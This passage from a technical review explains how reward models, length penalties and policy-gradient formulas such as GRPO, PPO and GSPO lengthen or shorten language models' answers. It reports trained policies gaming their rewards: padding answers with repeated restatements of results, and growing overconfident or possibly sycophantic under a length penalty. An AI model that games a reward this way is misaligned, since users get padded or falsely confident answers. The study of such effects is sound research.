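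Four runs applied this correction at different strengths. Strength is the spread of $b(\ell)$ within a group of eight answers, as a percentage of the score gap between correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy is measured on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, where the starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Strength of correction | Training updates | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
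|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The runs shared a starting policy, a critic, the order of the training data and the optimiser settings. Only the length term in the reward differed, and changing it was enough to make answers grow instead of shrink. This is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between score and length. The exact percentages are less reliable, because each setting had only one run and the runs lasted for different numbers of updates. The last run also reached the 5,120-token limit, which cut off 97% of its answers by the end, so the 33.6% increase probably understates how strongly the reward pushed answers to grow.

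A perfect correction should have left answer length unchanged. This one probably didn't because $b(\ell)$ is the same curve for correct and incorrect answers. With a closely related version of the curve, longer answers still scored lower among correct ones (a correlation of −0.26) but now scored higher among incorrect ones (+0.22). A policy could then increase its reward by making its incorrect answers longer.

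Much of the late growth in answer length in the last run was padding, and the answers got worse. The number of times an answer stated its own result rose from 1.8 to 68, and the share of answers that never finished their reasoning rose from 25% to 91%. Earlier in the run, though, answers got better as they got longer. At the run's peak, they were about 20% longer than at the start, and accuracy was higher than in any other run.

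Li and colleagues finally held length steady by converting the corrected score into a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, so an answer that had already passed gained nothing from a higher score. In three runs of at least 310 updates, average length stayed within 13% of its starting value. With the threshold but no length correction, answers shrank by 20% in 100 updates.

### What a length penalty changed besides length

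A policy can also respond to a correction by changing something other than length. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted a charge for tokens:

$$\tilde R = R - c\,\frac{n}{100},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $c$ was 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds, and then tested the policies on factual questions and asked how confident they were. TriviaQA asks for free-form answers to trivia questions.

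| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 41% |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 confidence would not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The penalty shortened answers by about a sixth. It also made the model more confident while it was getting more questions wrong. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the change.

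Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. That suggests the model could still recognise correct answers but gave them less often when it had to write its own. The cuts therefore removed some useful content as well as any padding, so the result is not simply brevity as defined here.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging. A phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds tokens, and reward models already score it badly. In *One Bias After Another*, adding that kind of phrase to the correct answer lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 27 points on average. The suggested explanation fits the rise in confidence better than it fits a 15-point fall on TriviaQA, which may have a separate cause.

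They call the general pattern reward bias substitution. When developers suppress one feature that the reward model overvalues, training can push harder on another. That other feature might also be sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter. Penalising length might therefore favour sycophancy, although the penalty produced no significant change in sycophancy in this experiment.

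### Measuring before predicting

The RLHF objective gives a simple rule for the first push on length. When training maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the starting model, the best policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Differentiating the average length with respect to $1/\beta$, which measures how hard training pursues the reward, gives

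$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{d(1/\beta)} = \text{Cov}(\ell, R),$$

where the covariance is over the policy's own answers to one prompt. Answers start to lengthen if the longer ones tend to score higher, and to shorten if they tend to score lower. Correlation gives the same sign but leaves out how widely lengths and scores vary, which also affects the size of the push.

A penalty of $c/100$ per token subtracts $(c/100)\,\text{Var}(\ell)$ from the covariance between reward and length, so a large enough penalty always reverses the initial push toward longer answers. By the same calculation, if the policy's more confident answers are usually its shorter ones, penalising length also raises confidence, even though the penalty does not depend on confidence.

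These covariances depend on the starting policy as well as the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this matters by constructing four starting policies for which the same correction to the same reward model leads to different outcomes in training. In one case the correction works, in another it works but shifts a second bias, and in the other two the true quality of the answers falls. A benchmark built on a fixed set of answers gives identical results for all four.

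To predict whether training will make answers longer or shorter, a developer therefore needs to sample many answers from the actual starting policy to the training prompts, keeping chat and maths separate, and first measure how score varies with length within each prompt. Where correctness can be checked, repeating the measurement separately for correct and incorrect answers shows whether length earns reward without making answers more correct. Based on the chat figures above, Skywork-Llama-8B should lengthen the answers of a policy like the small Llama model, while AllenAI-Llama-8B should shorten them slightly. The growth of Qwen3-8B's answers is consistent with the first prediction, though Qwen3-8B is a different policy. These experiments did not test the second prediction.

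The prediction holds only for the start of training, because the policy's answers soon change and the covariance changes with them. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing at least two unrelated starting models, either with a short trial run or by picking the best of many samples. They also suggest tracking confidence and sycophancy as well as length and correctness. They surveyed 30 published corrections for length and other biases, and found none with enough of these results to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

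## When does a reward for correct answers lengthen reasoning, and when does it shorten it?

A reward for correct answers lengthens reasoning when a model's longer attempts at a problem succeed more often than its shorter ones, and shortens it when they succeed less often. A correct answer earns the same reward whether it takes 100 tokens or 10,000, so length affects the reward only through its correlation with correctness. Training on such rewards has made reasoning grow steadily in some cases and shrink to almost nothing in others. It has also lengthened reasoning on questions where extra reasoning could not help.

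### The growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case of reasoning growing longer is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. DeepSeek applied GRPO to a base model, which had learned only to predict text, without first training it on worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The reward did not depend on length. Half of it came from checking the final answer or running the code against tests, and half came from checking that the reasoning was between the required tags.

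Over 10,400 training updates, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while the average answer grew steadily longer. The model checked its work more and tried more alternatives, and it used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often as at the start. The usual explanation is that longer reasoning solved more problems, so training reinforced it.

The results by difficulty fit this interpretation. On MATH, a benchmark with five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%, so most of the later gains came from problems where long reasoning is most likely to help.

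Still, accuracy and length rising together in one run doesn't prove that one caused the other, since training changed much else about the policy. The closest thing to an experiment came at update 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Length and accuracy both jumped, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to the higher limit. The old limit had held length down by cutting answers off before they could earn the reward, and some problems apparently needed longer answers.

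The same change makes the growth curve harder to interpret. Average length jumped partly because answers that used to stop at the limit could now continue. The word "wait" also became much more common after about update 8,000, so the new limit may have contributed as much to its rise as a gradual discovery by the model.

### Which rollouts succeed

An invented example shows how a reward that ignores length can make reasoning longer or shorter. A model makes eight attempts at a problem, four of 400 tokens and four of 1,200. Correct attempts score 1 and wrong ones score 0. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score, and the last two columns give the total advantage of the short attempts and of the long ones.

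| Problem | Short attempts correct | Long attempts correct | Total advantage, short | Total advantage, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working helps | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −1 | +1 |
| Working misleads | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +1 | −1 |
| Always solved | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Working helps, but answers stop at 1,000 tokens | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Training makes long attempts more likely in the first row, short ones more likely in the second, and neither more likely in the third. The last row is the same problem as the first but with a length limit. Every long attempt now fails, so training makes the short ones more likely.

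The covariance rule for reward models applies here too, and it takes a simple form when the reward is 1 or 0. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, then

$$\text{Cov}(\ell, R) = p(1-p)\,(\bar\ell_{\text{correct}} - \bar\ell_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where the last two terms are the average lengths of its correct and wrong answers to that problem. In the first row of the table, correct attempts average 1,000 tokens and wrong ones 600, so the covariance is 0.25 × 400 = 100. For a given gap in length, the push is strongest when the policy solves the problem half the time. It disappears when the policy always succeeds or always fails. GRPO's division by the spread of the scores changes the size of the push but not its direction.

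As with reward models, only differences between answers to the same problem determine whether the reward favors longer or shorter reasoning. Long answers may be wrong more often across a benchmark simply because models write more and make more mistakes on hard problems.

The formula also applies when length doesn't cause success. If the more careful attempts contain some repetition, training reinforces both the care and the repetition. Some of the added length under a reward for correct answers can therefore be padding, even when longer answers succeed more often.

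### Growth on questions already solved

In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected questions on which every rollout was correct at the start of training, and found that answers to them still grew longer. This suggests that usefulness doesn't explain all the growth, since answers to questions the model always solves have zero advantage and should otherwise have stayed the same length.

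A question can belong to this set even if the model sometimes gets it wrong. If the true success rate is 98%, all of 32 rollouts will be correct about half the time, and a later mistake would create a difference in reward that training could act on. But Wu and colleagues found the same growth in length on test questions, which the model never trained on. Rewards on those questions can't have lengthened the answers, so the growth must have come from training on other questions.

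The proposed explanation is that the hard training problems cause the lengthening. The same parameters produce every answer, so if training on hard problems makes the model more likely to write "however" or "wait", it may do so on easy problems too, and each such word can start another stretch of reasoning. As this account predicts, answers grew longer on both easy and hard test problems, especially the hard ones, and contained more of these words. The word counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a longer answer contains more of most words whatever made it longer.

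This kind of spill-over can also happen without a reward. When Wu and colleagues trained the same base model to imitate example solutions instead, its answers to the already solved questions also got longer.

They then tried to push length in the other direction using only easy questions. When all the rollouts for a question are correct, their method cuts off any that is more than three standard deviations longer than the average at that point and scores it again. The shortened rollout normally fails because it has lost its final answer. This affects only about 0.5% of rollouts, but GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, which gives each failure a large weight. In a group of 32 with one failure, the failed rollout has an advantage of about −5.6, while each of the others has +0.18.

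This test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a successor to R1-Zero. Its average answer on AIME 2024 shrank from 15,498 tokens to 3,342, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%. AIME problems are hard for such a small model, so pressure to shorten answers to easy questions may well have shortened its answers to hard ones too. However, training also capped all answers at about 4,000 tokens. With a cap of about 8,000, answers averaged 5,151 tokens and accuracy reached 52.2%, so the lower cap clearly contributed to the shortening and probably prevented some correct answers.

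### Collapse and explosion in audio reasoning

Rewarding correct answers can also remove most of the reasoning. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes sound as well as text, to answer questions about audio clips. Their ordinary GRPO run gave 90% of the reward for the correct answer and 10% for the required format, with no penalty for length. After a short plateau, answers shrank to nearly zero tokens by update 400.

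Another run added a reward based on rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for the reasoning. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the criteria for each question and judged whether each answer met them. A criterion might be whether the reasoning cites a particular sound, or whether it explains why a tempting option is wrong. During training, Gemini kept adding criteria that separated the better answers from the worse ones. Answers grew longer until their length became unstable and rose sharply. A third run also added a length penalty, and length stayed within a narrow band.

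The table gives each version's accuracy on three audio benchmarks.

| Reward | Length during training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 65.2% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Correct answer and format | fell to near zero | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| The same plus rubrics | grew without settling | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| The same plus rubrics and length penalty | stable | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

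Despite the collapse, the model scored ten points higher on MMAU than before training, so it could apparently learn to answer many of these questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. Yu and colleagues note that some audio questions require only accurate listening, and that further reasoning on them can introduce details that aren't in the clip. In that case shorter rollouts would succeed more often, as in the second row of the eight-rollout example. The benchmark scores fit this explanation, but they don't show whether correct answers were shorter than wrong answers to the same question.

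Some questions probably did need more reasoning. In one, a nephew asks his uncle for an impression, and the uncle groans about kryptonite. The nephew points out that this is Superman, and the uncle thanks him and says he has been practising. The models had to explain why he says this. The model trained by ordinary GRPO wrote a single sentence, which wrongly said that he wanted to explain that he was imitating Superman. The model trained with rubrics and the length penalty followed the conversation and recognised that the uncle had mistaken the correction for praise.

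Rubrics reward accurate listening as well as written reasoning, and either could have raised the scores, so the gain from rubrics doesn't show how much the missing reasoning had lowered scores. When the weaker GPT-audio-1.5 wrote and judged the rubrics, the results fell below those of ordinary GRPO. Rewarding the reasoning was therefore not enough by itself, and the quality of the criteria mattered.

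Length exploded because meeting another rubric criterion usually takes more words, so longer answers tend to score higher even if they are correct no more often. Adding the rubrics was enough to make length grow instead of collapse, and the comparison isolates the effect of the reward fairly well because the runs shared a starting model, data and algorithm.

### Very short answers in mathematics

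A model can end up giving short answers even on a task that benefits from long working. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained MiniCPM5-2B-Base, a small base model, on competition mathematics. Their five ordinary GRPO runs allowed up to 10,240 tokens per answer, but after training, answers averaged 1,208 tokens across the runs and 652 in the run with the shortest answers.

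These runs produced short answers, but training may not have shortened them, because the lengths before training aren't known. The reward also included a gradual length penalty that began at 8,192 tokens. That penalty could hardly shorten a policy's answers from 2,000 tokens to 652, since few of them would come near the threshold. But base models sometimes keep generating text until they reach the length limit, so the penalty may have had an effect early in training.

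The five runs used the same model and settings and differed only in which 2,048 problems they drew from one collection, yet their average lengths ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens. Random samples of that size should be about equally difficult, so average difficulty is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. Small differences early in training may have grown. If short attempts happen to do well at first, the policy produces fewer long ones, and training then has fewer chances to reinforce long attempts even if they would do better. If only one attempt in 100 is long, a group of eight has about an 8% chance of containing a long one.

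The shortest answers were probably too short. The run that averaged 652 tokens scored 24.7% across six mathematics benchmarks, and the next shortest, at 831 tokens, scored 26.8%. The average score for all five runs was 29.4%.

Liu and colleagues got much longer answers by changing only how each answer's advantage is spread over its tokens. Their method depends on the gap in probability between the policy's two most likely tokens at each position. Where the gap is small, the token gets a larger share of a positive advantage and a smaller share of a negative one. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with gaps of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20. If the answer's advantage is +1, the tokens get 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71. If it is −1, they get −1.71, −0.86 and −0.43. The average over the tokens still equals the answer's advantage in both cases.

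With this change, answers averaged 3,275 tokens and the average score rose to 36.0%. Most of the gain came on problems that ordinary GRPO solved only some of the time. Accuracy rose from 8.8% to 21.3% on problems that it solved at least once but in at most a quarter of attempts, compared with a rise of only about one point on those it solved more than three-quarters of the time.

One possible explanation, which Liu and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis, is that close calls often begin a new line of reasoning. Ordinary GRPO penalizes those tokens as much as any others when an answer fails, which could gradually remove the branches that make reasoning longer. Across all ten runs, longer average answers went with higher scores (a correlation of 0.87), but no run used the new method while holding answers to the old length. The longer answers may have raised the scores, or better training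 may have produced both. The reward for a correct answer was the same throughout, so it can't by itself determine how long answers become.

### The starting model and the task

The same kind of reward can lengthen one model's answers but not another's. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, used PPO to train two models of similar size on mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grew longer, while those from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. Ye and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the models had already learned. If Qwen already checked its work occasionally and Llama rarely did, Qwen would have produced more useful long attempts for training to reinforce.

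The task also mattered. When the same Qwen model was trained on programming problems, its answers did not get longer. But the two sets of problems may also have differed in difficulty, typical answer length and how often the model succeeded at first, any of which could change how the reward affects length.

Adding a small bonus for longer answers made the answers grow for both Llama on mathematics and Qwen on programming. Llama also began to check its results and reconsider earlier steps. The lack of growth without the bonus therefore doesn't mean that the models were incapable of longer reasoning.

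It may partly reflect a hidden charge for length in PPO. These runs used the same kind of drift penalty as RLHF, and this version of PPO subtracted it at every token, so the expected total reward was

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL},t},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL},t}$ measures the drift at token $t$ and is never negative, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the average charge were 0.0001 per token, an answer with 1,000 more tokens would lose another 0.1, or a tenth of the reward for being correct. This is the classical penalty per step in a milder form. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the same point about PPO, and notes that GRPO puts the drift term in the loss instead of the reward. The charge can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's answers in mathematics grew despite it.

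Starting length may matter too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as a base model and learned to write longer answers. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, models already trained to imitate long reasoning generally wrote less after further reinforcement learning, and often became more accurate. One of them, DeepScaleR-Preview, started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as their own experiment. On AIME 2024, its average answer length fell from 15,498 tokens to 9,430, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.3%. A model that starts with very long answers may have more unproductive reasoning to cut, and more answers that fail because they hit the length limit. Both effects would favour shorter answers, and these results don't distinguish between them.

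As with reward models, researchers could predict the first change in length by sampling answers before training, here comparing the lengths of correct and wrong answers to each problem. To test whether the extra working improves accuracy, they could make the model stop early on some randomly chosen attempts and continue on the others, then compare how often it was right.

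## Can the training formula itself change length?

The training formula can change answer length even when the reward ignores length, because the formula determines how much each token counts. GRPO, for example, divides an answer's loss by its number of tokens. This length normalisation favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones, so average length can rise or fall.

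### What dividing by length does

For a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{T_1}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{T_G}\right),\qquad S_i=\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $S_i$ adds up the contributions of its tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. It starts at 1, and the clip function limits how far one batch of answers can move it.

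The factor $1/T_i$ gives every answer the same total weight, so each token in a longer answer gets less weight. The table leaves out $1/G$, which is the same for every answer.

| Answer | Advantage | Weight of each token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew attention to this pattern. If one answer is ten times as long as another, each of its tokens gains only a tenth as much when both are correct and loses only a tenth as much when both are wrong.

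The two effects can cancel. Suppose a model chooses between a short and a long solution before it starts, and both succeed half the time. Choosing the short solution gets +0.01 when the answer is correct and −0.01 when it is wrong, while choosing the long one gets +0.001 and −0.001. Both average to zero, so neither choice becomes more likely.

Dividing reward by length favours short answers when they are right and long answers when they are wrong. These effects stop cancelling once the text shows how the attempt is going. If the model has run into a contradiction and will fail whatever it does next, stopping at 100 tokens gives each token a weight of −0.01, while going on to 1,000 gives each −0.001, so training favours going on. If the model has already found the right result, stopping at 100 tokens earns ten times as much per token as checking until 1,000, so training favours stopping. Without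 the division, the weight per token would be the same at either length, and training would favour neither choice on average.

The covariance rule from the earlier sections changes too. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, analyses an idealised model in which training can adjust the probability of each complete answer separately. For one prompt, the formulas there imply that average length starts to change in proportion to

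$$\text{Cov}\!\left(T, \frac{A}{T}\right) = -\bar T\;\text{Cov}\!\left(R, \frac{1}{T}\right),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $A$ is the reward minus its average, and $\bar T$ is the average length. Answers lengthen if $1/T$ is smaller on average for correct answers than for wrong ones. That often agrees with comparing average lengths, but very short answers now count heavily. Suppose a model's correct answers have either 10 or 2,000 tokens, equally often, and its wrong ones always have 500. The correct answers are longer on average, at 1,005 tokens, so an update without the division would lengthen answers. With the division, it shortens them.

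### Removing the division

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), replaces $1/T_i$ with a constant, such as one over the maximum length, and no longer divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards within a group.

The experiment compared the two formulas on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, using competition mathematics problems and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew under both formulas while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, answers tended to keep growing under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers substantially shorter while maintaining accuracy, as expected from the weights in the table.

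Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the division by length. Dividing by the spread gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, which could also affect length. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the correction also makes updates noisier, which makes sense because one very long rollout can now dominate an update.

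Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, although PPO's own formula adds up the tokens' losses without dividing by length. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where text comes in blocks of equal length and dividing by that length only changes the scale. Two projects that had reproduced the growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero with PPO therefore had the same length bias as GRPO in their code.

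### PPO on problems the model can't solve

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) derived the size of the effect for PPO in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. PPO's critic predicts the final reward from the text so far, and the advantage of each token depends on how that prediction changes afterwards. Suppose the prediction stays constant until the last token, when the actual reward minus the prediction is $R$. PPO then gives the last token an advantage of $R$, the one before it $\lambda R$, the one before that $\lambda^2 R$, and so on, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1.

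For a long answer and $\lambda$ below 1, these advantages add up to about $R/(1-\lambda)$. Averaging over the $T$ tokens of the answer and changing the sign, because training minimises a loss, gives

$$L \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}.$$

With the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$ and $R = -0.5$, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.5/(1,000 × 0.05) = 0.01. At 10,000 tokens, the loss is 0.001, so the longer failure has the lower loss. If $R$ is +0.5, the losses are −0.01 and −0.001, so the shorter success has the lower loss.

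The $T$ in this formula comes entirely from averaging over the answer, the same division that Liu and colleagues found in the PPO implementations. Without this division, the loss would be about 10 for a failed answer of either length.

The formula describes only the leading term, and small changes in the critic's predictions can outweigh it. If those predictions change by up to $\varepsilon$ per token, the remaining error can be about $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$, or 20 times $\varepsilon$. For the 10,000-token answer, a change of 0.00005 per token would be enough to match the leading term. The push should also fade as the critic learns. Once it predicts a reward of −0.5 for a hopeless problem, a failure matches the prediction and $R$ is close to zero.

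To test the prediction, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve in extensive sampling. Every answer received −0.5, so the reward did not favor any length. Answers still grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. This is the clearest sign that PPO can lengthen answers without increasing reward. But the correlation between loss and length is weaker evidence than it looks, because the loss contains a factor of $1/T$ and would fall with length anyway. A second run without the $1/T$ factor would have shown whether it caused the growth.

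Training on problems that a model sometimes solves had the opposite effect. PPO training on eight such problems from MATH cut the same model's average answer length across four benchmarks from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. Average accuracy rose only because of a science and engineering test, where it went from 40.6% to 53.1%. On the three mathematics benchmarks, it fell by one to three points. The formula predicts shorter answers when successes dominate, but rewarding correct answers would also favor shorter ones, since this model's correct answers were already much shorter than its wrong ones, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

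Fatemi and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues about GRPO. They argue that blaming the division by $T_i$ overlooks the sum it divides, which also grows with length. They are right about the total, since a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −1 whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000. But training adjusts individual choices, including the choice to stop, and each choice has a weight of −0.01 in the 100-token answer and −0.001 in the 1,000-token answer.

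They offer two theorems in place of that account. The first shows that when an answer has a negative advantage, making its end token less likely lowers the loss. But the same update makes every earlier token less likely too, including those where the model continued instead of stopping. If every continuation fails equally and the formula doesn't divide by length, these changes cancel on average, because the model samples stopping and continuing in proportion to their probabilities.

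Under the second theorem, when two correct answers have the same advantage, the first token of the shorter one is usually reinforced more strongly. This is due to a factor of $T_S/T_L$, the shorter length over the longer, which comes from the division by length that Dr. GRPO removes. The theorems therefore fit Liu and colleagues' explanation better than the dispute suggests.

### The same division with opposite results

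*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares training the same model with GRPO and with a related method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), changing only the loss function. The model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images as well as text, and the training questions came from ViRL39K, a collection on science, charts and diagrams. Answers grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO. Both methods divide by length, so the division alone can't explain the difference.

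The proposed explanation is clipping. The model writes a large batch of answers, and training then makes several updates from it. Once a token from a correct answer has become more likely by a set margin, or a token from a wrong answer less likely, clipping removes it from the remaining updates. GRPO applies this test to each token. GSPO applies it to the whole answer, using the ratio

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i},$$

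so a single clip can remove thousands of tokens at once.

In these runs, GSPO kept correct answers in the updates until $s_i$ rose above 1.0025, and wrong answers until it fell below 0.998. The margin for wrong answers was smaller, so GSPO removed more of them and correct answers dominated the updates. Among correct answers, the division favours the short ones. GRPO kept correct and wrong answers closer to balance.

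The exponent $1/T_i$ uses the answer's length a second time. If every token becomes 0.1% more likely, a 100-token answer becomes about 1.1 times as likely and a 1,000-token answer about 2.7 times as likely, but $s_i$ is 1.001 at any length. *VESPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for treating the two answers alike.

The correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by the answer's length and keeps GSPO's clipping. It prevented the vision model's answers from collapsing in length. Two text-only models trained on mathematics gave longer answers and were more accurate with LUSPO than with GSPO.

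| Model | GSPO, tokens | LUSPO, tokens | GSPO, AIME 2024 | LUSPO, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Since LUSPO changes only the weight of each answer, these results are good evidence that the division kept answers shorter under GSPO. They are weaker evidence about the clipping explanation. Running GSPO with the same margin for correct and wrong answers would test that explanation directly.

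A separate comparison kept GSPO and changed the training problems. With ViRL39K alone, the vision model's answers became much shorter. When the researchers added DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of mathematics problems that they paired with blank images, answers grew longer. Changing the problems reversed the direction of the change in length, as changing the formula had. The researchers attribute the growth to the more complex reasoning that the added problems require. Harder problems could lengthen answers by making long attempts more successful than short ones, or by producing more of the wrong answers that the division lengthens.

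### Equal tokens or equal answers?

Many developers now average over all the tokens in a group instead of averaging within each answer first, so every token has the same weight. *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses this method for a model with a short and a long reasoning mode. Averaging within each answer first would have given tokens in the long mode weaker updates, even though that mode handles the hardest problems.

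*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a task where the good rollouts are the long ones. A model that finds about 500 objects in an image may write more than 30,000 tokens, while one that gives up early may write a tenth as many. Dividing by length would give each token of the thorough answer a tenth of the weight of a token in the short one. It would also penalise each token of the short answer more heavily, so it wouldn't simply favour giving up. The system divides by a constant instead, as Dr. GRPO does.

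Giving every token equal weight also has a drawback, which *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls sign-length coupling. Suppose four correct answers have 500 tokens each and four wrong ones have 1,500 each. The wrong answers then supply 6,000 of the 8,000 tokens, so they get three times the total weight of the correct ones. Averaging within each answer first would give the two groups equal weight.

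Their compromise averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, then combines the two averages according to the number of answers in each group. Final accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks, was as follows.

| Training problems and model | Averaging by answer | Averaging by token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
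| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The balanced version did best in three of the four settings, though in two of those its lead was only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Averaging by token did worse than averaging by answer in three settings, so it isn't a safe default. Huang and colleagues found that averaging by token helps when answer lengths vary widely and hurts when correct and wrong answers differ a lot in length.

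### Why no weighting removes every bias

These papers use "bias" both for departing from the gradient of expected reward and for giving long and short answers unequal influence. An update that follows the gradient gives every token of an answer its full advantage, so a long answer has more total weight than a short one. An update that gives them equal influence has to divide by length, so it no longer follows the gradient. An update can avoid both kinds of bias only when all answers are equally long.

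Ding and colleagues (2026) present this conflict as an impossibility result in *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*. An outcome reward, which most reasoning training uses, is one score for the whole answer. According to Schwab, they study the conflict across several classes of policy and state their assumptions about what a policy can represent. Schwab adds that a biased update can still increase the reward, and works out when it does.

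In Schwab's simplest example, a policy has three possible answers: a wrong one of 100 tokens, given 10% of the time; a correct one of a single token, given 10% of the time; and a correct one of 100 tokens, given 80% of the time. Training adjusts one number per answer, and the policy computes its probabilities from these numbers. Dividing by length gives the one-token answer much more weight than the others. Per unit of step size, its probability initially rises by 0.0014, while the long correct answer's falls by 0.0017 and the wrong answer's rises by 0.0003. The update therefore makes answers shorter and less accurate, even though only correctness is rewarded.

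This loss may be temporary. Schwab also simulated a small decision process with short and long paths, starting from a policy with an average reward of 0.855. After 512 rollouts, the update that divided by length had lowered the average reward by 0.004, while the update that didn't had raised it by 0.021. After 8,192 rollouts, the average reward was 0.971 with division and 0.955 without it. Schwab designed the process to produce the early loss, and its shortest path always earned the full reward, so the results don't show which formula would do better on a language model.

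The weights on different answers might matter less if a model could fit every answer perfectly. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that for one training objective, which penalises squared errors in the probabilities of answers, any positive weights lead to the same ideal policy. Real models can't reach that policy, and the weights affect which errors remain. Dividing by length makes an error on a 100-token answer count ten times as much as an equal error on a 1,000-token one.

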